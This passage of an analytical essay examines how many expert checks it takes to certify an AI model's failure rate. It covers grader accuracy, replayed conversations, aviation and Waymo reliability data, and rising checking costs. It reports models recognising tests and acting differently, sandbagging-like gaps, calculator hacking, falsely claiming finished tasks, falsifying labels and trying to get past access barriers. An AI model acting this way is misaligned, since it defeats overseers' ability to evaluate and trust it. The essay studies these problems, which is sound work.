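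The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. At a million answers a day, a failure just below the limit would still occur almost 29 times a day. There is also little evidence that the audit catches everything that appears ten times. An audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was the only new kind of misbehaviour in the period, and it was fairly common.

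OpenAI also gives a lower figure, saying that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, 200,000 replies would contain one failure on average, and none at all 37% of the time, so counting failures is no longer useful. By the same reasoning as before, a new kind of failure would have to occur in at least 0.01% of replies to be found reliably in a sample of 200,000. Finding much rarer failures requires the methods in the previous section.

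### Who checked the graders?

GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, gave all the marks in the study. OpenAI cites earlier system cards as evidence that its graders are accurate. The GPT-5 card reports that a deception monitor caught 84% of the deceptive conversations in an internal dataset, and that 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive. People agreed with a separate grader of factual claims 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

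These figures don't show how accurate the graders are on 20 kinds of misbehaviour, most of which occur in fewer than one reply in 1,000. The share of marks that are correct usually falls as failures become rarer. Graders marked extremism in 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so false marks can't be more common than that, but all of those marks could be false.

OpenAI forecast how often its graders would mark a reply. If a grader makes the same mistakes before and after release, the forecast can be accurate even though the rate is wrong. Experts could recheck up to 100 marked replies of each kind to show how many of the marks are right. This would take at most 2,000 checks and cost about $33,000, a small amount for a company that replays hundreds of thousands of conversations.

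### Agents and public conversations

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because an unreleased model shouldn't act on live systems. OpenAI has another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools instead. It first tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A judge model saw pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. When the simulating model had little information, the judge wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, the code files, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

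Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each flag took five hours to check, experts could check all 107 for about $54,000. OpenAI cautions that these results are a better guide to risks inside the company than to outside use, where the tasks are different.

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. For the three newest models, Williams and colleagues report that predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on recent private conversations.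 When used to predict which of two models would behave better, predictions based on WildChat were right 63.9% of the time.

In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, 5% of predictions missed the real rate by a factor of more than 11. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains little that resembles such work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting.

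Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar misconduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. However, WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, their ranking was almost the same as Petri's. They don't know whether this is because ordinary chats predict how models behave when the stakes are high or because Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary faults.

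### When the checked examples have shaped the model

Suppose experts find three failures among 299 answers, and the developer trains the model until it gets those three questions right. A second test on the same questions may then show no failures even if the overall failure rate has hardly changed, because those questions no longer give a random sample of the model's failures.

Choosing between versions causes a milder form of this problem. If a developer tests ten versions on 299 answers each, and all ten have a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have a clean result, assuming their failures are unrelated. To allow for the choice, the developer could require 528 clean checks of each version, which is 2,290 more checks in total. It is much cheaper to pick a version using the old checks and then check 299 new answers from it, which costs $5,000.

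Retesting on the same examples is worse, because each result can influence the next version. If the developer learns only whether the model passed, k results can lead to at most 2^k different versions, and the bound has to allow for all of them. For a limit of 1%, each pass-or-fail result adds about 69 checks, so ten results raise the requirement from 299 clean checks to 988. A developer who sees the failed answers learns far more, so it is safer to use those examples to improve the model and draw new ones for certification.

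OpenAI similarly built some of its tests for GPT-6 Astra only after training had finished. In one of these, the model runs into a barrier during a task, such as a message denying access. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra tried to get round the barrier in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%.

A fresh sample can also show that an improvement is real. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as one of its targets in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 64% lower for sycophancy than GPT-4o. In a random sample of real replies, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users.

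### When the model recognises a test

A model that never fails would produce the same test results as one that always recognises a test and never fails in one, but gets one in ten answers wrong in real use. No number of tests can distinguish them, so the first model's clean record is not evidence of safety unless there is some other reason to rule out the second.

More checks do help if the model fails to recognise some tests as tests. The essay *Deployment Awareness* argues on these grounds that test recognition is less dangerous than it seems. Suppose a model recognises a share a of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but behaves in the rest as it would in real use. If its failure rate in real use is p, its failure rate in tests is (1 − a)p.

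| Share of tests recognised | Clean checks for a 1% limit | Cost at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | $5,000 |
| 50% | 598 | $10,000 |
| 90% | 2,995 | $50,000 |
| 99% | 29,956 | $500,000 |
| 100% | No number is enough | – |

The team has to know the value of *a*, and the tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests must give it the same opportunities to fail as the ones it does. The second condition is doubtful, because the tests most likely to tempt a model into deception are often the most contrived, and so the easiest to recognise.

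Current models are good at spotting tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best. OpenAI's standard tests were even easier to spot. GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% to 100% of them, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

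It is much less clear how often models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another in which explicit reasoning about being in a test had little effect on behaviour. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments on deception in which removing such reasoning could make covert misbehaviour more common, and OpenAI accepts that test awareness has already influenced some alignment results. Most models probably don't behave very differently in tests, but some do, including in tests of deception, where wrongly passing a model would do the most harm.

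Test awareness also seems to be growing. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that signs of it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one large training run. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra, the model mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. In one task, Astra falsified labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, but Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

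Counting only the cases where a model mentions being tested can miss many where it notices the test but doesn't say so. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence is no evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of all six models they studied.

A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside software projects in simulated security exercises, and often considered that the exercise might not be real. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can be harmed, the results overstate the danger.

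Replaying real conversations removes most of the obvious signs of a test. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, about the same rate as for real ones. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in that experiment, whereas a new model has to continue an older model's. Li and colleagues found that the older model's style remained detectable even after they regenerated the last nine messages. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. The imitated tools may also have revealed that the sessions were replays.

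The most reliable remedy is to check a random sample of the answers the model has already given to real users. The model then has no test to recognise, and 299 clean checks again cost $5,000. However, users are exposed to any failures before the checkers find them. A developer can limit this exposure by giving the new version to a random 1% of users. At a failure rate of 1%, those users would receive about 100 bad answers a day, compared with 10,000 under a full release.

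## Is testing enough when failures must be extremely rare?

Suppose the assistant's developer wants to promise that, on average, fewer than one of tomorrow's million answers will recommend a fatal drug dose. The failure rate then has to be below one in a million. By the rule of three, it takes three million clean checks to show this with 95% confidence, which is three times as many answers as the promise covers. The same ratio holds for any number of future uses, V. Fewer than one expected failure means p < 1/V, so the number of clean checks is

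n ≈ 3V

At ten minutes each, these checks cost $50 million, so it would be cheaper to have experts read all of tomorrow's answers before users see them. A promise for a whole year would take about 1.1 billion checks and cost $18 billion. That promise would also be fairly weak, because a true rate just below the limit would leave a 63% chance of at least one fatal dose during the year.

Sampling works much better when some failures are tolerable. Showing that V uses will produce fewer than k failures on average takes about 3V/k checks, all without a failure. For a model used a million times a day, a limit of 1,000 failures a day therefore takes only about 3,000 checks.

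### Tests that would last a million years

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

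In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once every ten billion hours on average, so seeing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

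Faster testing helps only some systems. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight contains 360,000 chances to fail. If a system received only one input a day, and each input took a tenth of a second to test, the full test would last 1.3 years. But Butler and Finelli note that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody also has to decide whether each output is correct. For an AI assistant, an expert needs ten minutes to judge each output.

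Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If progress continued at the same pace, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. The common bugs turn up first, so the remaining ones are increasingly rare. Any fix can also introduce a new bug, and the only evidence that it hasn't is another long run without failures.

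Littlewood and Strigini describe certification rules for airliner software that required good engineering practice rather than a numerical failure rate, because no available method could confirm such a rate. Such practice may well produce very reliable software, but nobody can tell how reliable it is until it has been in use for a long time.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini showed that if all you know about a system is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is only one half.

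The same result holds for checks of an AI model's answers. Suppose we start with a *flat prior*, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Imagine that each trial draws a random number between 0 and 1, and fails if the number is below p. Under the flat prior, p is itself a random number between 0 and 1. A run of n clean trials therefore means that p is the smallest of n + 1 random numbers, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). By the same argument, 2n clean trials have a probability of 1/(2n + 1). Given that the first n trials were clean, the chance that the next n are clean too is

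(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

which is just over one half. After 299 clean checks it is 300/599, or 50.1%.

This is compatible with the 95% bound of 1%, because even at a failure rate of 0.5%, another 299 answers would usually contain a failure. After n clean checks, the chance that the next V answers are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + V + 1). Raising that chance to 95% takes about 19V clean checks, or 19 million to cover one day of the assistant's answers.

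Littlewood and Strigini admit that a flat prior is unrealistic. Before the first check, it gives a 50% chance that the assistant gets most of its answers wrong. They therefore asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million more. In one of their examples, the person would already have to put that chance at 46%, and in another at 49.9%. They conclude that the person has to believe the system is reliable from the start.

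That is a little too pessimistic. Their formula also allows a prior that spreads belief more widely, from systems that fail within hours to systems that almost never fail. With one such prior (a = 0.1003 and b = 1 in their notation), 1,000 clean hours raise the chance from 25% to 50%. So a short test can raise confidence, but someone who starts out seriously doubtful will still be doubtful afterwards.

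### Using evidence from before the test

A developer usually knows something about a model before testing it, such as how similar models have performed. This knowledge can in principle reduce the number of checks needed. But a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone could defend a prior that detailed.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the part of the prior that they can justify. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

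Suppose a team wants to show that a model fails at most once in 10,000 answers, and earlier evidence makes it 90% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000. The least favourable prior puts that 90% at exactly one in 100,000, the worst rate it allows. It puts the other 10% just above one in 10,000, where a model breaks the limit but is most likely to pass the test. After n clean checks, the odds that the model meets the limit are

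odds = (0.9/0.1) × (0.99999/0.9999)ⁿ

Reaching a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 8,300 clean checks. The next table shows how much this result depends on the strength of the prior.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean checks needed | Cost at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| None used (rule of three) | 29,956 | $500,000 |
| 50% | 32,700 | $545,000 |
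| 80% | 17,300 | $288,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 | $138,000 |
| 94% | 2,140 | $36,000 |

With a prior confidence of only 50%, the team needs more checks than with no prior at all, because the method assumes that all the remaining doubt lies just above the limit. (The first row is also a slightly different claim, since a 95% confidence level is not a 95% probability.)

The saving depends on the 90% being justified. If the evidence justified only 50%, 8,300 clean checks would leave the team 68% sure instead of 95%. A track record is the obvious source of such confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes. In this example, a success is a model that fails at most once in 100,000 answers, and showing that would take about 300,000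 clean checks for each of the eight earlier models. The new model also has to resemble the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini could find no measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

The method has attracted most interest for driverless cars. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, propose it because road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also says the method could make the testing feasible, but only for someone who is already fairly confident in the car.

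### What 271 million driverless miles show

The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research institute RAND, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

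Ten years later, the distance no longer looks impossible. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published an analysis of the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. The analysis compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 377 | 67 |
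| Serious injury or death | 21 | about 1 |

For injuries, this is strong evidence. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, that is consistent with a reduction of 85% to 99%.

The choice of comparison probably affects the result more than chance does. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In San Francisco, the institute found a reduction of only 35%, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), whereas Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. Both figures can be right, because a car may avoid most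 injury crashes and still have many minor collisions.

The evidence about deaths is far weaker. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Even if there had been no deaths, the 95% upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate. But any of the three or so crashes in the most serious category could have been fatal. If one was, the upper bound on fatal crashes rises to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, and if all three were, to about 2.9. The data are therefore consistent with a death rate above the national one or well below it. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads.

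Cars with 95% fewer serious crashes probably also kill fewer people. Waymo supports this with simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful prior evidence, but it depends on how accurate the simulation is. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, makes the more general point that a bound from simulated tests holds only if the simulator is close enough to the real system.

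The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), warns that today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo replies that splitting the data would leave too few miles for each version, which is true but doesn't solve the problem. Its cars drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. Even if one version had driven all of them without a death, the upper bound for that version would be about six deaths per 100 million miles.

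Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, so its good record on city streets could not have revealed problems there. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. Nobody was hurt, but six days later the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo had already suspended freeway rides in May and changed its software after similar incidents, so the fix had apparently not worked.

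More driving will settle some of these questions, but slowly. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that it would take five billion miles to show a 20% improvement in the death rate. At Waymo's pace of about four million miles a week, that would take 24 years. The paper objects that the calculation uses the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, but five billion miles would include over 40 deaths, so the error should be small.

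Most AI developers can't learn as much from ordinary use as Waymo can. A serious crash is hard to overlook, so every mile driven is in effect a checked example that no expert has to review. But when an assistant gives a wrong drug dose, the user may never find out, so a million answers without a complaint are much weaker evidence of safety than a million miles without a crash.

### Sharing the burden among several safeguards

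Testing rarely has to be the only safeguard. Waymo's cars can call on remote staff when they get into difficulty, and a hospital can have software or a pharmacist check every dose an AI assistant recommends. Each part can then fail much more often than the system as a whole.

Suppose the assistant recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers, and a dose checker misses one dangerous dose in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, a dangerous dose reaches a patient once in a million answers. Showing that each part fails no more than once in 1,000 times takes about 3,700 checks without a failure for each part, if the 5% risk of error is split evenly between the two claims. Testing both parts takes 7,400 checks and costs $123,000, while testing the whole system takes three million checks and costs $50 million.

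This calculation depends on *independence*, which means that the checker is no more likely to miss a dose when the assistant has got it wrong than at any other time. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(assistant fails) × P(checker misses it, given that the assistant failed)

Multiplying the two separate failure rates is correct only if the checker misses the assistant's dangerous doses at its ordinary miss rate. If the checker can't recognise 10% of them, perhaps because both systems rely on the same outdated drug database, about one answer in 10,000 will contain a dangerous dose that the checker misses, which is 100 times the rate calculated under independence.

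Failures can coincide even without a shared database, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose 1% of questions are hard, and two separately built systems each fail on a random 10% of those and never on the rest. Each system fails on one question in 1,000. Both fail on 10% × 10% of the hard questions, which is one question in 10,000 overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only one question in a million. Littlewood and Strigini give this as a reason why systems built by independent teams don't fail independently.

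Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, accept that using several versions improves reliability to some extent, though experts disagree about how much.

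Assuming that programs fail independently can change the estimated failure rate enormously. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each output, each failing once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, a system running once per second would fail about once every 100 million hours. Without that assumption, we can conclude from the individual failure rates only that the chance of system failure in any hour is between zero and about 1%.

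A team can avoid assuming independence by testing the dose checker on the assistant's own mistakes. But to show that the checker misses at most one in 1,000, the team needs 2,995 dangerous doses, and the checker must catch them all. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, collecting that many takes about three million answers, as many as the team needed to begin with. Importance sampling or planted errors can supply dangerous doses faster, provided that they resemble the real ones. A weaker claim needs far fewer examples. If the checker catches 59 out of 59 real mistakes, it probably misses at most 5%, which would cut the rate at which dangerous doses reach patients by a factor of at least 20, again without assuming independence.

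Safeguards are also less likely to fail together if they work in different ways. A question that misleads one language model may well mislead a second, but a rule that rejects any dose above a drug's maximum doesn't depend on the question. Such a rule is also simple enough for engineers to verify by formal proof. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping safety functions in separate, simple parts for this reason, and designing the surrounding system so that no piece of software has to be almost perfect. They cite British nuclear guidelines that don't let anyone assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support a claim at that level.

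Monitoring changes what a developer has to promise. If a hospital stops using the assistant after the first confirmed dangerous dose, the failure rate has more effect on how soon that dose occurs than on how many patients are harmed. This is true only if staff notice the failure quickly.

Limiting use helps by making V smaller. Suppose the developer allows dosing questions in only one hospital, where staff ask 1,000 a month. To promise fewer than one expected failure a month, the developer then needs about 3,000 clean checks, which cost $50,000. Pharmacists could do those checks by reviewing every answer for the first three months, before anyone acts on it. This would protect patients during those months. If all 3,000 answers were sound, it would also justify relaxing the reviews afterwards, as long as the model and the kinds of questions stayed the same.

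## Can expert checking keep pace with longer and more complex work?

For more than fifty years, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has invited readers to report errors in his books, which include *The Art of Computer Programming*. In November 2026 he paused this because readers with AI models now send reports faster than he can read them, as he explains in *Moratorium* (Knuth, 2026). Any report that arrives after 25 November has to wait until he has published an updated list of known errors for the book it concerns.

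Knuth also drew a random sample of the recent reports and found that the vast majority repeated errors other readers had already sent in. He therefore knows roughly what the pile contains without having read it all. If he drew 30 reports at random and all were repeats, he could be 95% confident that at least 90% of the pile were repeats, whether it held 500 reports or 50,000. But he needs the new errors to correct the books, and somebody has to go through every report to find them.

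The same distinction applies to AI models. 2,995 checks with no failures are enough to put a failure rate below 0.1%, however many answers the assistant gives, but catching every failure before it reaches a user means checking every answer. The length and difficulty of the answers are the concern when bounding a rate, because they can make each of the 2,995 checks more expensive.

Knuth's halt is limited evidence of a wider crisis, because he is one man who insists on verifying everything himself. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026) compares his situation to overloaded bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report software flaws, but notes that he hasn't called most of the reports imaginary. Repeats are also fairly easy to deal with. If nine reports in ten are repeats, a program that groups reports of the same error could cut his reading to about a tenth, though he might miss a new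 error that it put in an old group.

Some AI-assisted reports have been well worth reading. Knuth (2026) writes in *Recent News* that a reader used Claude to find a serious bug in a program Knuth had put online around 2001. He also lists difficult exercises in which nobody has reported a mistake, and suspects that nobody has checked them carefully.

### What happens if tasks keep getting longer

The checks discussed so far already differ in price. An acne patient's monthly fee pays for three minutes of a physician's time, and labelling a contract cost nearly 800 times as much as those three minutes.

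To project how the price will change, we need to know how fast the work is getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

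Suppose checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it. A 27-hour task then takes 2.7 hours to check, and 2,995 checks take about 8,100 hours and cost $810,000. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold a year, so the same number of checks would cost $8.2 million a year later.

The tenth is an assumption, and the projection depends heavily on it. The table shows the cost of 2,995 checks at $100 an hour under four assumptions.

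| Time per check | Now (27-hour tasks) | In one year (272 hours) | In two years (2,743 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, whatever the length | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2.7 hours now, then growing with the square root of the length | $810,000 | $2.6 million | $8.2 million |
| A tenth of the task | $810,000 | $8.2 million | $82 million |
| As long as doing the task | $8.1 million | $82 million | $820 million |

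The cost would stay at $810,000 only if checking time fell tenfold each year as a share of task time, to 1% after one year and 0.1% after two.

A developer could run out of time for checking before it runs out of money. Fifty reviewers working full time could finish 8,100 hours of checking in about four weeks. A year later, the same team would need about nine months. By the time they finished, models would be handling tasks six times as long at the current pace, and the developer would probably have replaced the version under test.

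The growth rate seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long METR's tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. That would put growth at between 8 and 13 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier essay, also put growth at tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no sign of that yet. If growth slowed to METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months, the cost would rise to $2.7 million after a year instead of $8.2 million.

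The 27 hours are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between the people METR timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting today's cost between $350,000 and $1.9 million. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

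### A 27-hour task is one the model fails half the time

A bigger problem with the projection is that a model with a 50% success rate has only about a one in 1,000 chance of ten clean checks in a row, and practically no chance of 2,995. No developer could honestly claim a failure rate below 0.1% on such tasks, however much it spent on checking.

For work this unreliable, the useful measure is the failure rate itself, which takes far fewer checks to estimate. Estimating a rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 checks, which would cost $104,000 at 2.7 hours each. If the horizon grew tenfold, the same estimate at the new horizon would cost about $1 million. Failed work can also be quicker to check, because a reviewer may stop at the first fatal error. If half of the tasks fail, and the first fatal error is equally likely to occur at any point in a failed task, the reviewer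 reads about three quarters of the work on average.

A model could meet a strict limit only on much shorter tasks, which take experts little time to check. As a rough guide, suppose every hour of a task carries the same risk of a fatal error. A model that fails half of its 27-hour tasks would then fail 1% of 23-minute tasks and 0.1% of tasks that take a little over two minutes.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for the models. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending a model's time horizon from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore much harder than extending it from three minutes to 30,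 although both are tenfold increases. There is no obvious reason why human time should be a better guide to how hard the result is to check.

Real work may also be shorter than METR's tasks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, Naam's figures imply tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with almost 27 hours for the extrapolation. For the same models, the gap is smaller but still a factor of 33 to 41. If the typical task took 12 minutes and checking took a tenth of that, 2,995 checks would cost about $6,000.

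Naam is right that we should estimate the effort of checking from the tasks people actually give models. But these tasks may be short partly because staff give models small pieces of work that they can check quickly, in which case the data already reflect the effort of checking. Some of the failures may also be on tasks that nobody could have done, an objection Naam discusses.

### The fastest growth is in work that programs can check

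The projection applies a growth trend from one kind of task to the checking costs of another. METR's trend comes mostly from tasks with a checkable answer, which a program can often mark, and running a program 2,995 times costs very little.

Models have improved fastest on work that can be checked automatically, because the same checks make it easy to train on. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration on several measures, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical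 arguments and did worse than people.

This makes the projection less severe, because the work that needs human judgement is probably not getting ten times longer each year. It is less encouraging for anyone hoping that AI judges will take over checking that work, since they would have to do tasks like scoring philosophical arguments.

Automatic tests can also miss much of what people care about, even in software. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a standard set of programming problems, because of poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. A good set of tests can do most of the checking if only changes that break the program count as failures, but maintainers have to review the code if any change they would reject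 counts. At a rejection rate near 50%, though, about 100 reviews are enough to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points.

### The argument that checking will limit everything

Some economists expect the shortage of checkers to shape the whole economy. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that once machines can do most work cheaply, growth will depend on how much of that work people can verify. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In the simplest version of their model, every task has a number i between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for tasks that are harder to automate. Each task has two costs:

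cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K stands for computing power and the knowledge available to AI systems, w for the expert's wage, t for the time until the true outcome is known, and S for the experience experts have built up. A task is worth automating if automating it costs less than the wage. People can afford to verify it if verifying it costs less than a budget, B.

These two conditions divide work into four zones:

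| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The share of tasks that are cheap to automate is w × K, up to a maximum of 100%. If computing power and knowledge grow tenfold, a share of 8% becomes 80%. The cost to verify doesn't depend on K, so it stays the same, and many of the tasks that become cheap to automate fall in the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will often use AI for these tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while others bear much of the risk.

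They also expect verification to get more expensive. Experience grows with practice and fades at a rate d:

yearly change in S = practice − d × S

Practice, whether through ordinary or simulated work, takes up the same fixed supply of human time as overseeing AI. If machines take over the routine work that juniors used to learn from, there will be fewer experienced people to check the machines. In the paper's fuller version, experts also speed up their own replacement, because each correction they make becomes training data.

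Losing experience raises the cost of checking slowly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people spend half their time on work that builds experience, and a tenth of their experience fades each year. Their experience, S, then settles at 0.5/0.1, or 5. If they cut that work to a tenth of their time, S eventually falls to 1 and checks cost five times as much. After one year, though, S is still 4.6 and checks cost only 8% more. A tenfold yearly increase in the length of tasks would matter far more in the near term, but lost expertise would be harder to restore.

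The conclusion that automation outpaces verification follows from leaving K out of the cost to verify. If AI can help with checking, that cost also falls as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues consider this case. They accept that AI checkers would nominally close the gap, but assume that these checkers share the blind spots of the systems they check, and multiply the rate at which AI drifts from human intentions by a penalty "much greater than 1". Their pessimism therefore depends on the size of that penalty. Earlier examples showed that shared blind spots are real, but how much they matter surely differs between tasks such as checking citations and judging a business strategy.

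The paper's definitions also favour its conclusion. When a check becomes something a machine can measure, such as a software test, Catalini and colleagues count it as ordinary production rather than verification. Verification is then by definition work that machines can't do, so it is not surprising that verification remains scarce.

Catalini and colleagues' measure of the gap between automation and verification also has a flaw. It is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. If both shares are 60%, the gap is zero, and their equation for drift gives no drift. But the two groups might overlap by as little as 20% of all tasks, which would leave 40% automated and unverified. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from such tasks, which they call the Runaway Risk Zone, and use the gap as a rough gauge of the zone's size.

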